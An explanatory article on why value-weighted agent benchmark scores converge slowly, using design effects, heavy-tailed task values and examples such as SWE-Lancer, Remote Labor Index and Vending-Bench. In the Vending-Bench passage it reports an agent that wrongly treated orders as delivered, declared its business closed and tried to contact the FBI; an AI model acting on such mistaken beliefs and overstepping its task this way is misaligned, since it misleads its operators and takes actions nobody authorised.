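# Why skewed payoffs make agent benchmark scores slow to converge

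## What is an agent benchmark score an estimate of?

An agent benchmark is a set of tasks that researchers give an AI agent to measure what it can do. They usually summarize the results as one number, such as the share of tasks the agent completed. Developers quote these numbers when they release a model, and many frontier developers have also committed to using measures of specific capabilities to decide which safeguards a model needs (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*).

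An agent benchmark score is an estimate because researchers test the agent on a limited set of tasks, with a limited number of tries at each, and would have got a different score with other tasks. The likely error depends on the number of tasks and on how the benchmark's designers combine the results. In some benchmarks, tasks differ so much in length or monetary value that a few of the largest determine the total. Such a score is much less certain than you would expect from the number of tasks, and adding more tasks reduces the uncertainty only slowly.

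### From instructions to pass or fail

An agent is a language model plus a program, called a scaffold or harness, that lets the model act. The harness runs the model's commands on a computer, returns the results, and repeats this until the work ends. A benchmark score therefore measures the model and harness together, as Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains.

A task is one job with a rule for scoring the result. An attempt is one try by an agent at one task, and a scorer is the code that applies the rule. (Much of the literature has "trial" or "run" for an attempt and "grader" for a scorer.)

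One illustrative task in Anthropic's guide is to fix a security hole that lets anyone log in to a web application by leaving the password field empty. To set up such a task in Terminal-Bench, a widely used benchmark of command-line jobs, the designer would write an instruction in plain English and pack the application's code into a container, an isolated software environment that starts out identical every time. The designer would also write tests and supply a working solution to prove that the job is possible.

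The attempt begins when the container starts. The agent reads the instruction, looks for the code that handles logins, edits it, runs the application to test the change, and edits again. Fixing a small bug may take a dozen commands. The tasks in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) have the same format but require far more work, and agents take hundreds of steps before they succeed or run out of time.

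The system copies the test files into the container and runs them only after the agent has stopped. One test tries to log in with an empty password and another with no password value, and the application must reject both. According to Inspect Evals' *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, the documentation of a public version of the benchmark, the agent passes only if every test succeeds. An agent that blocks empty passwords but overlooks missing ones therefore gets 0, the same as an agent that did nothing.

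The agent's claims about its own work do not count. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent says it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Some tasks have no natural pass mark, and their scorers return a grade between 0 and 1. Kwa and colleagues convert these grades to pass or fail using a threshold for each task, set to represent human performance.

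Scorers can also be faulty. Anthropic mentions a problem found in an audit of Terminal-Bench, where a task asks for a script without saying where to save it but the tests check only one location, so an agent can fail through no fault of its own. Standard errors and confidence intervals do not reveal such mistakes.

The same agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, because language models produce their output partly at random. Each task therefore has a success probability, written p, which is the chance that a given agent passes it on a single attempt. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a results page from METR, the research organisation behind Kwa and colleagues' paper, shows how p varies between tasks. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 passed about a third of the tasks on every attempt,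 failed about a third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest.

### These tasks, or the work they stand for

If an agent scores 50% on a benchmark, the score could be an estimate of how many of those same tasks it would pass, on average, over many attempts. It could also be an estimate of how often the agent would succeed at a whole kind of work, such as repairing software, of which the tasks are a sample. Most readers care about the second estimate, because they would use the agent on tasks outside the benchmark.

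Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, assumes that a benchmark's questions are drawn at random from an infinite, unseen "super-population", and treats the score as an estimate of the average over that whole population. Anthropic's plain-language companion to the paper, *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), uses the terms "question universe" and "luck of the draw". Miller had question-and-answer tests in mind. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, apply the same idea to agents, where chance affects both which tasks end up in the benchmark and how each attempt goes.

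*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), names the two targets. It calls performance on the questions in the benchmark "benchmark accuracy" and performance across the broader set of similar questions "generalized accuracy".

Suppose an agent always passes 50 of a benchmark's 100 tasks and always fails the other 50. Running the benchmark again gives 50% every time, so the score is an exact measure of performance on these tasks. Yet a fresh set of 100 tasks from the same population could easily contain 43 that the agent passes, or 58. More attempts at the old tasks cannot reduce that uncertainty, because they give no information about tasks outside the benchmark. Milletarì and Kundu make the general point that more attempts can make the error on the benchmark's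 own average arbitrarily small, but the population average stays uncertain even if the success probability of every task in the benchmark is known perfectly.

There is some disagreement about when each target is appropriate. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) considers the fixed benchmark the right target for uses such as reporting results on a published benchmark and comparing two models on the same problems. Miller, however, treats the comparison of two models as a sampling problem too. The right target seems to depend on the claim being made. The fixed tasks are enough to support the claim that model A scored higher than model B on this benchmark, but the claim that model A is better at this kind of work is about the population of tasks. The choice can change the conclusion, because two models may differ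 significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, as NIST notes in *New Report*, its summary of the publication.

Benchmark designers usually choose tasks deliberately, often because a machine can score them, rather than drawing them at random. Kwa and colleagues say that in their own suite, no task involves other agents, very few punish a single mistake, and the environment typically stays the same unless the agent changes it. Real work is often different. The population behind a benchmark is therefore best thought of as the tasks the same designers would have written if they had continued. An interval for that population accounts for sampling error, but Milletarì and Kundu warn that no number of attempts corrects an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

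### Why error falls with the square root of n

The standard error of a score is how much the score would typically vary if researchers repeated the evaluation with new tasks each time, measured as the standard deviation across repetitions.

Let μ be the pass rate in the task population, and let the agent make one attempt at each of n tasks drawn independently. Each outcome is 1 with probability μ and 0 otherwise, so its variance is μ(1 − μ). Variances of independent outcomes add, which gives the number of passes a variance of nμ(1 − μ). The score is that number divided by n, and dividing a quantity by n divides its variance by n². Hence

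$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{n}}$$

In practice, analysts use the observed pass rate in place of μ. A 95% confidence interval is then the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The figure 1.96 comes from the bell-shaped normal curve, which the average of many independent outcomes approximately follows. If researchers repeatedly drew new sets of tasks and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true μ.

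At a 50% pass rate, where the error is largest, the formula gives these values:

| Tasks (n) | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 points | about 30% to 70% |
| 100 | 5 points | about 40% to 60% |
| 400 | 2.5 points | about 45% to 55% |
| 1,600 | 1.25 points | about 47.5% to 52.5% |

Quadrupling the number of tasks halves the chance error in the score, because lucky and unlucky outcomes partly cancel. Going from 100 tasks to 400 doubles the error in the number of passes, from about 10 to about 20, but as a share of the tasks the error falls from about 10 percentage points to 5. Halving it again takes another 1,200 tasks, which is a lot of work when each one takes an expert days to build and an agent hours to run.

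Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks and allows one attempt at each, so a score near 50% has a confidence interval of about plus or minus 10 points. *FlyAOC* (2026) notes that the original papers for several influential agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench, WebArena, GAIA, AgentBench and OSWorld, report scores without formal confidence intervals, and it attributes the omission to the cost of running agents.

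The n in the formula is the number of tasks, not the number of attempts. Milletarì and Kundu simulated the mistake of counting attempts instead. They gave each of 20 tasks a random success probability between 0 and 1, then generated 20 attempts at each task. The average pass rate over the 400 outcomes was 48%. As an estimate for the population of tasks, that average has a standard error of 7.3 points. Treating the 400 outcomes as 400 separate tasks gives 2.5 points, about a third of the correct figure. With more attempts per task, the mistaken figure keeps shrinking, while the correct one levels off because there are still only 20 tasks.

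For the 20 tasks alone, the only source of error is random variation between attempts, which comes to 2.0 points. The usual formula can therefore also overstate the error. NIST notes that it makes the interval too wide when the target is performance on the fixed benchmark, because it includes variation from the choice of tasks.

### Three kinds of score

This arithmetic assumed that tasks count equally, as they do in an equally weighted pass rate. Each Terminal-Bench 2.0 task counts for 1/89 of the score, whether it takes a person ten minutes or a day.

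A value-weighted total adds up what the completed tasks are worth, most naturally in money. The SWE-Lancer benchmark, as Kwa and colleagues describe it, consists of 1,400 freelance software tasks with real payouts that come to more than $1 million. If task i has value $v_i$ and the outcome $s_i$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the share of the money earned is

$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i s_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{v_i}{\sum_j v_j}$$

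where $w_i$ is the task weight, the share of the total score that the task carries. Valuable tasks gain influence through their price: one that pays $10,000 moves the total as much as a hundred that pay $100.

Other scores come from a fitted curve. The best-known example is METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. The tasks include picking out a shell script in a list of four file names, which takes a person 3 seconds, and speeding up a trading simulator, which takes 8 hours, and some take even longer. METR plots success against task length, fits a smooth falling curve, and finds where it crosses 50%. A strong agent passes most of the short tasks, so its curve crosses 50% among the few long ones, and the results on those tasks largely determine its score.

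The confidence intervals on such a score can be very wide. In a January note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) estimates a time horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) regards the selection of tasks as the most important source of uncertainty, since only about 230 tasks cover the range from one second to more than 20 hours.

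Scores like these converge slowly, meaning that adding tasks narrows the interval much less than the task count suggests. If one task holds half of a benchmark's total value, passing or failing it moves the score by 50 points, whether the other half is split among 50 small tasks or 500. Several hundred very unequal tasks may estimate a score no more precisely than twenty equal ones, in which case statisticians would say the effective number of tasks is about twenty. If task values have a reasonable ceiling, the square-root rule still holds in the long run, so quadrupling the tasks halves the error, but the error starts out much larger. Without such a ceiling, the error can fall more slowly than this rule predicts, because each larger batch of tasks tends to include a new one big enough to dominate the total.

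## How does a skewed spread of task values slow convergence?

Lucky and unlucky outcomes cancel well only if no task counts for much more than the rest. Weighting tasks by their value weakens this cancelling when those values are skewed. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of agents for workplace tasks, lists time-weighted and price-weighted scores among the measures already in use.

### The variance of a weighted score

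We treat the weights $w_i$ in the value-weighted score, $\sum_i w_i s_i$, as fixed, and assume for now that the outcomes $s_i$ are independent and all have the same variance, V. If the average pass rate is μ, V is μ(1 − μ) as before, which is 0.25 at a pass rate of 50%.

Multiplying a random quantity by w multiplies its variance by w². Task i therefore contributes $w_i^2 V$, and because variances of independent quantities add,

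$$\text{Var}(\text{score}) = V \sum_i w_i^2$$

If all n tasks count equally, each weight is 1/n, the squared weights add up to 1/n, and the variance is V/n, as in the equally weighted case. To find how many equal tasks would give the same precision as the weighted benchmark, set V/m equal to the variance above and solve for m. The answer is the effective number of tasks:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

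The design effect is the actual number of tasks divided by the effective number. Since each weight is a task's value divided by the total value,

$$D = \frac{n}{n_{\text{eff}}} = n\sum_i w_i^2 = \frac{\text{mean of } v_i^2}{(\text{mean of } v_i)^2} = 1 + \text{CV}^2$$

where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the values divided by their mean. The last step holds because the mean of the squares equals the squared mean plus the variance. A benchmark with a design effect of 4 needs four times as many tasks as an equally weighted one for the same precision. At the same size, its standard error is twice as large.

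The statistician Leslie Kish proposed these formulas for survey research. Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri (1999), in *A model based justification of Kish's formula for design effects*, describe a survey that interviews one person per household. A person from a large household represents more people and so gets a larger weight, much as an expensive task does. Researchers who evaluate language models now use the same formula. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), which reweights test questions before comparing models, reports an effective sample size that is 90% of the actual size in the median comparison and 14% in the worst.

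Skew is so costly because the weights enter as squares. A task with ten times the weight of another contributes a hundred times the variance. The largest weight alone sets a limit, since the sum of the squares cannot be smaller than the largest square:

$$n_{\text{eff}} \le \frac{1}{w_{\max}^2}$$

The effective number can't exceed 100 if one task carries 10% of the score, or four if one task carries half. The largest weight is therefore useful to publish. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), a paper on estimating the quality of language-model systems, recommends showing it to warn readers when a single item dominates.

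### A hundred tasks, five of them large

Suppose a benchmark has 95 tasks worth $100 each and 5 worth $10,000 each. The five large tasks account for $50,000 of the $59,500 total, or 84% of the score. Each large task has a weight of 0.168, compared with 0.00168 for a small one.

The squared weights of the five large tasks add up to 5 × 0.168², or about 0.1412, and those of the 95 small tasks add up to only 0.0003. The total is 0.1415, so the effective number of tasks is 1/0.1415, or about 7, and the design effect is about 14.

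If an agent has a 50% chance of success on every task and attempts each once, the standard error of its score is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.1415}$, or 18.8 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus about 37 points. With a hundred equally weighted tasks, the interval would be plus or minus about 10 points.

An agent that succeeds half the time nearly always earns close to 8 of the 16 points from the small tasks, and each large task it passes adds almost 17. Its scores therefore cluster around 8%, 25%, 42%, 58%, 75% and 92%, depending on how many of the five large tasks it passes. One time in 16 it passes all five or fails all five, and scores about 92% or 8% when its expected score is 50%.

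To match the precision of 100 equal tasks, the designer would need about 1,415 tasks in the same proportions, around 71 of them large. Survey planners also use this shortcut. They work out the sample size for a simple random sample and then adjust it by the design effect, as Zipf and Valliant (2026) describe in *Design Effects and Effective Sample Size*.

The value of the added tasks matters more than their number. Another 100 tasks worth $100 each would raise the effective number of tasks from 7 to only 9.6, and the interval would still be about plus or minus 32 points. Five more $10,000 tasks would raise the effective number to 12 and narrow the interval to about plus or minus 28 points. Either addition also changes what the score measures, because it shifts large tasks' share of the total.

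### When large tasks are harder, or resemble one another

The calculation assumed that every outcome has the same variance. Little and Vartivarian point out in *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?* that Kish's formula needs roughly constant variance and works well when the weights are mostly unrelated to the outcomes. Agent benchmarks often violate the second condition, because agents tend to fail more on long tasks, which tend to carry the large weights.

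If each task has its own variance $V_i$, the variance of the score is $\sum_i w_i^2 V_i$. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), a test of how well agents learn unfamiliar games from experience, takes the square root of this sum, where $w_i$ is each game's weight and $V_i$ is its variance across repeated trials. The result covers luck in the trials but not the choice of games.

Suppose the agent in the 95-and-5 example has an 80% success probability on small tasks and 5% on large ones. Its expected score is 17%. Applying Kish's formula to the overall pass rate of 76% gives an interval of plus or minus 31 points, while the version with separate variances gives plus or minus 16. An agent that almost always fails the large tasks has results on them that vary little, so skew slows convergence most when the success probability on large tasks is near 50%.

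Computing that narrower interval requires already knowing that the success probability on large tasks is 5%. Five attempts cannot establish this, because an agent with a 45% success probability would still fail all five about one time in twenty.

*An Approximate Design Effect for Unequal Weighting* (Spencer, 2000) gives a correction for surveys in which the outcome is correlated with the chance of selection. For a benchmark, estimating the variance separately for large and small tasks is usually simpler, if there are enough large ones.

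Outcomes can also be dependent, since tasks in one family, such as several repairs to the same program, tend to succeed or fail together. Gabler and colleagues' model includes a correlation ρ between outcomes in the same family. When every family has b tasks, Kish's combined formula multiplies the design effect by 1 + (b − 1)ρ, and they prove that this product is an upper limit on the combined design effect under their model.

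How close a benchmark comes to that limit depends on how its large tasks are spread across families of related tasks. For example, the hundred tasks could form 20 families of five, with a correlation of 0.3 within each. If every large task is in a different family, the design effect rises only from 14.2 to 14.5. If all five large tasks are in the same family, it rises to 31, and the effective number of tasks falls to about three.

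### Values spread over a continuous range

When task values vary continuously instead of taking only two prices, a common model is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the value follows a normal curve. Each standard deviation on the log scale then multiplies the value by a fixed factor instead of adding a fixed amount, so a task one standard deviation above the median might be worth three times the median.

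Let m be the average of the natural logarithm of value and λ its standard deviation. The mean value is $e^{m+\lambda^2/2}$ and the mean squared value is $e^{2m+2\lambda^2}$. Dividing the second by the square of the first gives the design effect:

$$D = \frac{e^{2m+2\lambda^2}}{e^{2m+\lambda^2}} = e^{\lambda^2}$$

The median cancels, so only the spread matters. Because λ is squared and then exponentiated, the design effect grows very quickly:

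| Log standard deviation (λ) | Value one standard deviation above the median | Top tasks holding half the total value | Design effect | Top tasks supplying half the mean squared value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times the median | 16% | 2.7 | 1 in 44 |
| 1.5 | 4.5 times | 6.7% | 9.5 | 1 in 740 |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 2.3% | 55 | 1 in 32,000 |

The last column shows why a small sample understates the design effect. At λ = 2, half of the mean squared value comes from the most valuable tasks, about one in every 32,000. A benchmark of 100 tasks will almost certainly contain none of them. More than a third of such benchmarks will not even contain a task from the top 1%, and without the top 1% the design effect of the distribution is 6.5 instead of 55. The effective number of tasks also cannot be less than one, so a sample of 40 tasks cannot have a design effect above 40, even if the population's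 is higher.

In *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions*, Taleb and Douady (2014) studied a closely related measure, the share of a total held by its largest items. They proved that a sample understates this share on average at every sample size. In one very skewed distribution they simulated, the top 1% held 66% of the total, but the average estimate was 41% from samples of 1,000 and still only 61% from samples of 100 million. They add that lognormal values produce the same bias, which grows as the variance rises.

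A design effect calculated from a benchmark's tasks is correct for that benchmark, even if it understates the effect for a larger one. If 100 tasks have a design effect of 6.5 and the pass rate does not depend on task value, their score estimates that rate about as precisely as a score from 15 equally weighted tasks. But the design effect may not stay at 6.5 as the benchmark grows, because a larger benchmark picks up more valuable tasks, and each takes weight away from the rest.

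The largest of n tasks is roughly at the one-in-n level of the distribution. At λ = 2, cutting the distribution off at that level gives a design effect of 6.5 for 100 tasks and 23 for 10,000. Going from 100 tasks to 10,000 therefore raises the effective number of tasks from about 15 to about 430, a factor of 28 instead of 100. The error falls to about a fifth, rather than the tenth expected under the square-root rule. For any lognormal distribution, the rule holds only once the benchmark is large enough to contain the tasks that dominate the variance.

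If agents find the largest tasks harder, a benchmark that lacks those tasks also overestimates the share of value an agent could earn across the whole population of tasks. Its confidence interval doesn't reflect this bias.

### Pareto tails and infinite variance

A Pareto distribution can have an even heavier tail. If the least valuable task is worth 1, the chance that a task is worth more than x is $x^{-\alpha}$, so a smaller α means more very valuable tasks. At α = 1.5, one task in 1,000 is worth more than 100 times the minimum, and one in a million is worth more than 10,000 times the minimum.

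When α is above 2, both the mean and the variance are finite. When α is between 1 and 2, the mean is finite but the variance is infinite, so the design effect grows without limit as the sample size increases.

The size of the largest task gives the rate of convergence. Among n tasks, the expected number worth more than x is $n x^{-\alpha}$, which equals one when x is $n^{1/\alpha}$. The largest task is therefore worth roughly $n^{1/\alpha}$, while the total grows in proportion to n. Drawing or missing that one task shifts the average by about

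$$\frac{n^{1/\alpha}}{n} = n^{-(1-1/\alpha)}$$

At α = 1.5, the error shrinks as $n^{-1/3}$, the inverse cube root of the number of tasks. With 1,000 tasks, the most valuable task is worth about 100 out of a total near 3,000, or 3.3%. With 8,000 tasks, it is worth about 400 out of 24,000, or 1.7%. Halving the error takes eight times as many tasks, compared with four times as many under the square-root rule.

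| Tail exponent (α) | Error shrinks as | Tasks needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| above 2 | $n^{-0.5}$ | 4 times as many |
| 1.8 | $n^{-0.44}$ | about 5 times |
| 1.5 | $n^{-0.33}$ | 8 times |
| 1.2 | $n^{-0.17}$ | 64 times |
| 1.1 | $n^{-0.09}$ | about 2,000 times |

The same exponents apply to a value-weighted share. Its error depends on the sum of the squared weights, most of which comes from the few largest tasks. At α = 1.5, the effective number of equally weighted tasks grows only as $n^{2/3}$, so making a benchmark 1,000 times larger increases that number only 100 times.

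*Bandits with heavy tail* (2012), on choosing repeatedly between options with uncertain rewards, contains a proof of the upper limit on this error. Suppose that the average of $|X-\mu|^{a}$ is at most M for some power a between 1 and 2, where X is a single value and μ now stands for the true mean value. Then the chance that the sample average overshoots μ by more than η is at most

$$\frac{3M}{n^{a-1}\eta^{a}}$$

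The proof sets a cut-off at nη. Few samples contain any value further than that from the mean, and the values inside the cut-off have a finite variance, so standard methods can handle them. Holding the probability constant and solving for η gives an error of order $n^{-(1-1/a)}$. For a Pareto distribution, a can be set just below α, which gives the exponents in the table. The proof includes an example of a quantity that is nearly always zero and very occasionally enormous, which shows that the bound is tight.

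Using a different estimator of the mean cannot restore the square-root rule. Devroye, Lerasle and colleagues (2015) proved in *Sub-Gaussian mean estimators* that, for every method of estimating the mean, some distribution satisfying the same kind of condition produces errors of this order. They also discuss the median of means, which splits the data into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of those averages. Its typical error shrinks at a similar rate to that of the ordinary average, but very large errors are much rarer.

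These worst-case results apply to someone who knows little about the distribution. An analyst who knew that values followed an exact Pareto curve could estimate α and calculate the mean from it, and the square-root rule would apply again. Taleb and Douady favour estimating the parameters first for concentration measures, but they warn that convergence is still extremely slow when the curve is only approximately Pareto and α is close to 1. Benchmark designers have a few hundred tasks at most, so they are unlikely to know the shape of the tail that precisely.

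### Slow convergence and no convergence

The score approaches the true mean in every case so far, but not when α is 1 or below, because the mean task value is then infinite. The sample average keeps climbing as tasks are added, with jumps whenever a new largest task appears.

A score measured as a share of total value stays between 0% and 100%, but it does not converge as tasks are added. At α = 0.5, the squared weights add up to one half on average in the limit of many tasks, so the effective number of tasks stays at around two, whether the benchmark has a thousand tasks or a million. The score still depends on whether the agent passed the latest task with a very large value.

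Any actual benchmark has finite variance, because it has a finite list of tasks with a largest value. Anyone with the price list can calculate the effective number exactly. Infinite variance is a property of a model of the population from which the tasks came. Pakes reports a reasonable objection to such models from the physics of financial markets, which is that real returns cannot be arbitrarily large, so an acceptable model should have a finite variance. Human jobs also have limits on length and price.

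A ceiling on task values guarantees that the square-root rule eventually applies, but this guarantee is less useful when the ceiling is high. For Pareto values with α = 1.5, the design effect is 3.7 when the distribution is cut off at 100 times the smallest value, 34 at 10,000 times, and 334 at a million times.

With the ceiling at 10,000 times the minimum, only one task in a million would reach it without the limit. A benchmark of a few hundred tasks contains nothing close to that value, so its error shrinks almost as if there were no ceiling. Santini (1999), in *Heteroskedastic Lévy flights*, studied the same delay in random walks with a ceiling on step size. The ceiling makes the variance finite, so the sum of the steps eventually approaches a normal distribution, but this can take considerably longer if the walk alternates between calm and turbulent periods.

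For a benchmark of realistic size, whether the variance is finite matters less than it does in theory. A lognormal distribution with λ = 2 has finite variance and a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5 has infinite variance, but in a sample of 200 tasks from either one, a few tasks largely determine the score. The benchmark's actual task weights are therefore a better guide to its precision than any assumption about the tail.

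### Fixed weights and unbounded profits

Skew in task lengths or prices doesn't slow the convergence of an equally weighted pass rate. Each outcome is 0 or 1, so its variance is at most 0.25 even if one task takes a minute and another takes a month. Hoeffding's inequality, which Devroye and colleagues cite, bounds the error of such an average whatever the true pass rate. With 100 independent tasks, the score is within 13.6 percentage points of the true rate at least 95% of the time.

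The inequality also holds for fixed weights if n is replaced by the effective number of tasks. For the 95-and-5 benchmark, the guaranteed margin becomes 51 points, which rules out almost nothing. Convergence is slow because high-value tasks get large weights. Designers can avoid this by counting tasks equally, but an equally weighted pass rate does not measure how much of the value an agent can earn.

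When task weights are fixed, designers can calculate the effective number of tasks from the price list before any agent runs, and the score must fall between 0% and 100%. But under some scoring rules, the weights depend on the agent's results. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* that under the leaderboard rule of SWE-fficiency, a benchmark for speeding up software, an agent's worst ten tasks out of 498 carried between 58.5% and 82.8% of the score weight.

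Reporting a score in dollars earned, instead of as a share of the dollars available, adds another source of error. Suppose 100 tasks are drawn at random from a population in which 5% are worth $10,000 and the rest $100. An agent that passes every task always earns 100% of the available value, but its dollar earnings depend on how many $10,000 tasks are drawn. Those earnings average $59,500, with a standard deviation of about $21,600. This variation largely cancels in a share, because the number of $10,000 tasks affects both the amount earned and the amount available.

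Spencer's formula for estimated totals includes this extra variation. If success is unrelated to value, the design effect for dollars earned is

$$1 + \text{CV}^2 + \frac{\mu}{1-\mu}\,\text{CV}^2$$

where μ is the pass rate. With the values in this example and a pass rate of 50%, it comes to about 27, roughly twice the design effect for the share.

Profit from an open-ended activity, such as trading or running a shop, is harder still to estimate, because no price list limits what the agent can gain or lose. Suppose a trading agent makes $100 on each of 999 attempts in 1,000 and loses $200,000 on the other. On average, it loses about $100 per attempt. But a test of 100 attempts has about a 90% chance of including no losses. The evaluator would then see a $100 profit on every attempt, and the usual formula would give a standard error of zero.

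A similar problem arises in importance sampling, which estimates an average from weighted random draws, a few of which can carry most of the weight. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015) proves that the variance estimated from the draws is an unreliable test of convergence, because it can become small long before the estimate is accurate. The sample size in the theorem is extremely large, but the paper also gives ordinary examples in which the test fails. More attempts would eventually expose the trading agent's losses, but until a loss occurs, its recorded profits look the same as those of an agent that really does make $100 every time.

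## Which agent benchmarks are dominated by a few tasks, and should those tasks count for more?

Several well-known agent benchmarks depend on a few tasks, for different reasons. In the Remote Labor Index, a collection of freelance projects, one project accounts for 16% of the total value. Vending-Bench consists of a single simulated business. SWE-Marathon weights its tasks equally but has only 20 of them. Whether the largest tasks should count for more depends on what the score is used for, and the weighting can change which agent ranks first.

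### Freelance jobs with a price

OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark weights freelance software jobs by their value. It has about 1,400 jobs, which pay about $700 on average. The jobs come from the hiring site Upwork, according to *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (2025), which introduces a similar benchmark.

The precision of the score also depends on how much pay varies around the average. If every job paid $700, the effective number of tasks would be 1,400, and a score near 50% would have a 95% interval of plus or minus 2.6 points. A design effect of 10, roughly that of the Remote Labor Index, would reduce the effective number to 140 and widen the interval to plus or minus 8.3 points. SWE-Lancer's score would still be more precise than one from a benchmark of 100 equally weighted tasks.

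A similar benchmark has over 1,100 programming tasks with estimated prices. In the paper, the average price is about $306 and the total is roughly $1.6 million, but 1,100 tasks at $306 each come to only about $340,000. This discrepancy should be resolved before anyone uses the prices as weights.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of work, including product animations, floor plans and web games. Most of its 240 projects come from freelancers who supplied the brief, the input files and their own finished work. Three evaluators vote on whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects that pass, with every project weighted equally.

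About 228 of the projects have a price. The median price is $200, the mean is $633, and the highest is $22,500 out of a total of $143,991. The most expensive project therefore has a weight of 0.156 in a dollar-weighted score. Even if the other 227 shared the remaining value equally, the squared weights would add up to 0.0276, so the effective number of tasks, which is the reciprocal of that sum, cannot be more than 36.

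Mazeika and colleagues describe the prices as roughly lognormal, which allows a better estimate. In a lognormal distribution, the mean divided by the median is $e^{\lambda^2/2}$, and squaring that ratio gives the design effect:

$$D = \left(\frac{\text{mean}}{\text{median}}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{632.6}{200}\right)^2 \approx 10$$

A dollar-weighted score on these projects is about as precise as an equally weighted score on 23 projects. Human completion times are also skewed, with a median of 11.5 hours, a mean of 28.9 and a maximum of 450. The same formula gives a design effect of 6.3 for a time-weighted score, so a score on the roughly 200 projects with a recorded time is about as precise as an equally weighted score on 32.

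### The same results counted by project and by dollar

Mazeika and colleagues report both an equally weighted score and the dollars each agent earned. The project counts below follow from the automation rates.

| Agent | Projects passed | Automation rate | Dollars earned | Share of all dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 6 | 2.5% | $1,720 | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 2.1% | $1,280 | 0.9% |
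| Grok 4 | 5 | 2.1% | $858 | 0.6% |
| GPT-5 (command line) | 4 | 1.7% | $1,180 | 0.8% |
| ChatGPT agent | 3 | 1.3% | $520 | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 0.8% | $210 | 0.1% |

Grok 4 is one project ahead of GPT-5 but $322 behind it. I would not read much into either difference, since both are small.

Every agent's share of the dollars is about half its automation rate or less. The projects that Manus passed were worth about $287 on average, well below the mean of $633. Agents may do worse on expensive projects, or the gap may be luck, because most small samples from a skewed distribution miss the expensive items that pull up the mean. If prices are lognormal, six projects picked at random would total less than Manus's $1,720 about 30% of the time, so its gap is weak evidence that price affects success. The other agents show the same pattern, but they may have passed many of the same easy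 projects.

The paper gives bootstrap confidence intervals for its Elo ratings, which rank agents by comparing their work head to head, but none for the automation rate or the dollar figures. An approximate 95% interval for Manus's automation rate runs from 1% to 5%. For the dollar share, an effective sample size of 23 gives a standard error of about 3 percentage points, more than twice the share.

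Skew did little practical harm while every agent scored close to zero, but it matters more now that scores are higher. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives an automation rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (November 2026) relayed Anthropic's figures of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, about 21.3% for Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. If all 240 projects counted, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are one project apart.

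At 41.3%, the equally weighted score has a 95% interval of about ±6 points. A dollar-weighted score at the same level would have an interval of about ±20 points if success is unrelated to price. The $22,500 project alone would move the dollar-weighted score by almost 16 points, as much as Fable 5's entire automation rate.

### One business, a few attempts

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) has only one task, running a vending machine at a profit. Each agent is given $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. It emails suppliers, orders stock, sets prices and collects the takings. Its score is its final net worth, averaged over five attempts.

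The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged $2,218, but its worst attempt ended at $476. Only three of the five attempts increased its net worth. The other two ended at $500 or less, so those three must have averaged at least $3,360. In the shortest attempt, the agent mistakenly treated its orders as delivered and failed to stock the machine. It then declared the business closed and tried to contact the FBI when the daily charges continued.

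When attempts like these are averaged, a few very profitable ones account for most of the money and so dominate the result, just as a few high-value tasks can dominate a total.

The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, lasts a simulated year and scores only the final bank balance. Its leaderboard does include a measure of spread:

| Agent | Average balance |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 ± $1,074 |
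| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 ± $2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 ± $1,181 |

The strength of this evidence depends on what the ± means. GPT-6 Astra leads Opus 5 by only 1.8 standard errors of the difference if the ± is the standard error of the average, but by about four if it is the standard deviation of single attempts. The $245 difference between Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 is well within the noise either way.

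In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Grok 4.7 averaged $10,537 over six attempts and Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235. Andon Labs says this is the first time a Grok model has beaten the newest Claude Opus. The difference of about $1,300 is similar to the ± figures on the leaderboard, so I would want more attempts before concluding that Grok 4.7 is better. More attempts are affordable, since each one costs $104 with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra.

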